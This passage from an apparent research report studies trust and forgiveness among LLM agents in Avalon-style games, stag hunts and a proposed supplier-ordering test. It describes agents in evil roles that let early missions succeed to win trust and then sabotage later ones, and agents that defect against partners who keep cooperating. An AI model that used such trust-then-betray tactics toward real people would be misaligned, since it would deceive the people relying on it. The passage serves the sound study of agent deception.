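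In one series, the same five agents played 50 games, each with two evil players. Ellawela counted approving words such as "trustworthy" in the agents' notes on the first 20 games. Over the remaining 30, the two players who had received the most approving words got 46% more places on mission teams than the two who had received the fewest.

All five agents ran on the same model and their roles were random, so each had a two in five chance of being evil in the next game, whatever roles it had played before. The extra places given to favoured players therefore look like a mistake, although the study doesn't check whether those players drew good roles more often in the later games. By game 35, two agents were warning that relying on past games could be a trap.

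Memory may still have helped the good team. Across Ellawela's games with five to ten players, the evil team won a total of 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without. The agents may have learned how evil players in general tend to behave, which would remain useful when the roles changed. But the samples are small, and games that share a memory are not independent.

Evil players sometimes let early missions succeed to win trust, then sabotaged later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the model had a medium or high allowance for reasoning, and in 27 of 76 other five-player games when the allowance was low. Early cooperation from a capable agent is weak evidence of good intentions, as with Sobel's enemy, which behaves like a friend while little is at stake.

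### Too much forgiveness or too little

The evidence that some agents forgive too much is fairly strong. Qwen and Llama kept hunting stag with a partner that had never kept its word, and earned less than a fifth of what the agents that stopped earned. Continuing was a losing choice under any reasonable estimate of the partner's honesty.

It is harder to show that an agent forgives too little. GPT-4 gained from defecting because its partner never retaliated. The exploited Gemini agents that defected also gained points in that round, because their partners almost always cooperated. The case with the random deceiver comes closest, but there the agents mostly failed to return together, and each had some reason to stay out.

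A better test would use the earlier example of a shop that needs 40 or 80 crates, can order any amount in between, and is 90% sure that the supplier's agent is honest. The experimenters would tell the shop's agent how often honest suppliers make mistakes, then show it one false report. Its next order would show how much it still believes the supplier. If the next report is "80", the best orders, calculated as before, are as follows.

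| Honest agent's error rate | Best order with no false report | Best order after one false report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 60 |
| 1% | 78 | 63 |
| 5% | 76 | 69 |
| 20% | 71 | 69 |

An agent forgives too little if it orders 60 after a false report no matter how often honest suppliers err, and too much if it still orders about 78 when honest suppliers never err. The error rate should be low, because at 20% a false report hardly changes the right order.

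The agent should also state how likely it thinks the next report is to be true. The negotiation experiments suggest that it might give a sensible probability and then place an order that doesn't follow from it. In that case, it would need better instructions for using its beliefs rather than a better way of forming them.

To test deterrence as well, the experimenters would need to have the two agents keep dealing with no known end, and make the supplier's agent lie more when the shop forgives quickly. They could then compare the shop's total earnings with what it would earn by following fixed rules, such as disbelieving the supplier for one week after a lie, for six weeks, or forever (grim trigger). The comparison might show that an agent was right to stay suspicious for longer than its beliefs alone would justify.
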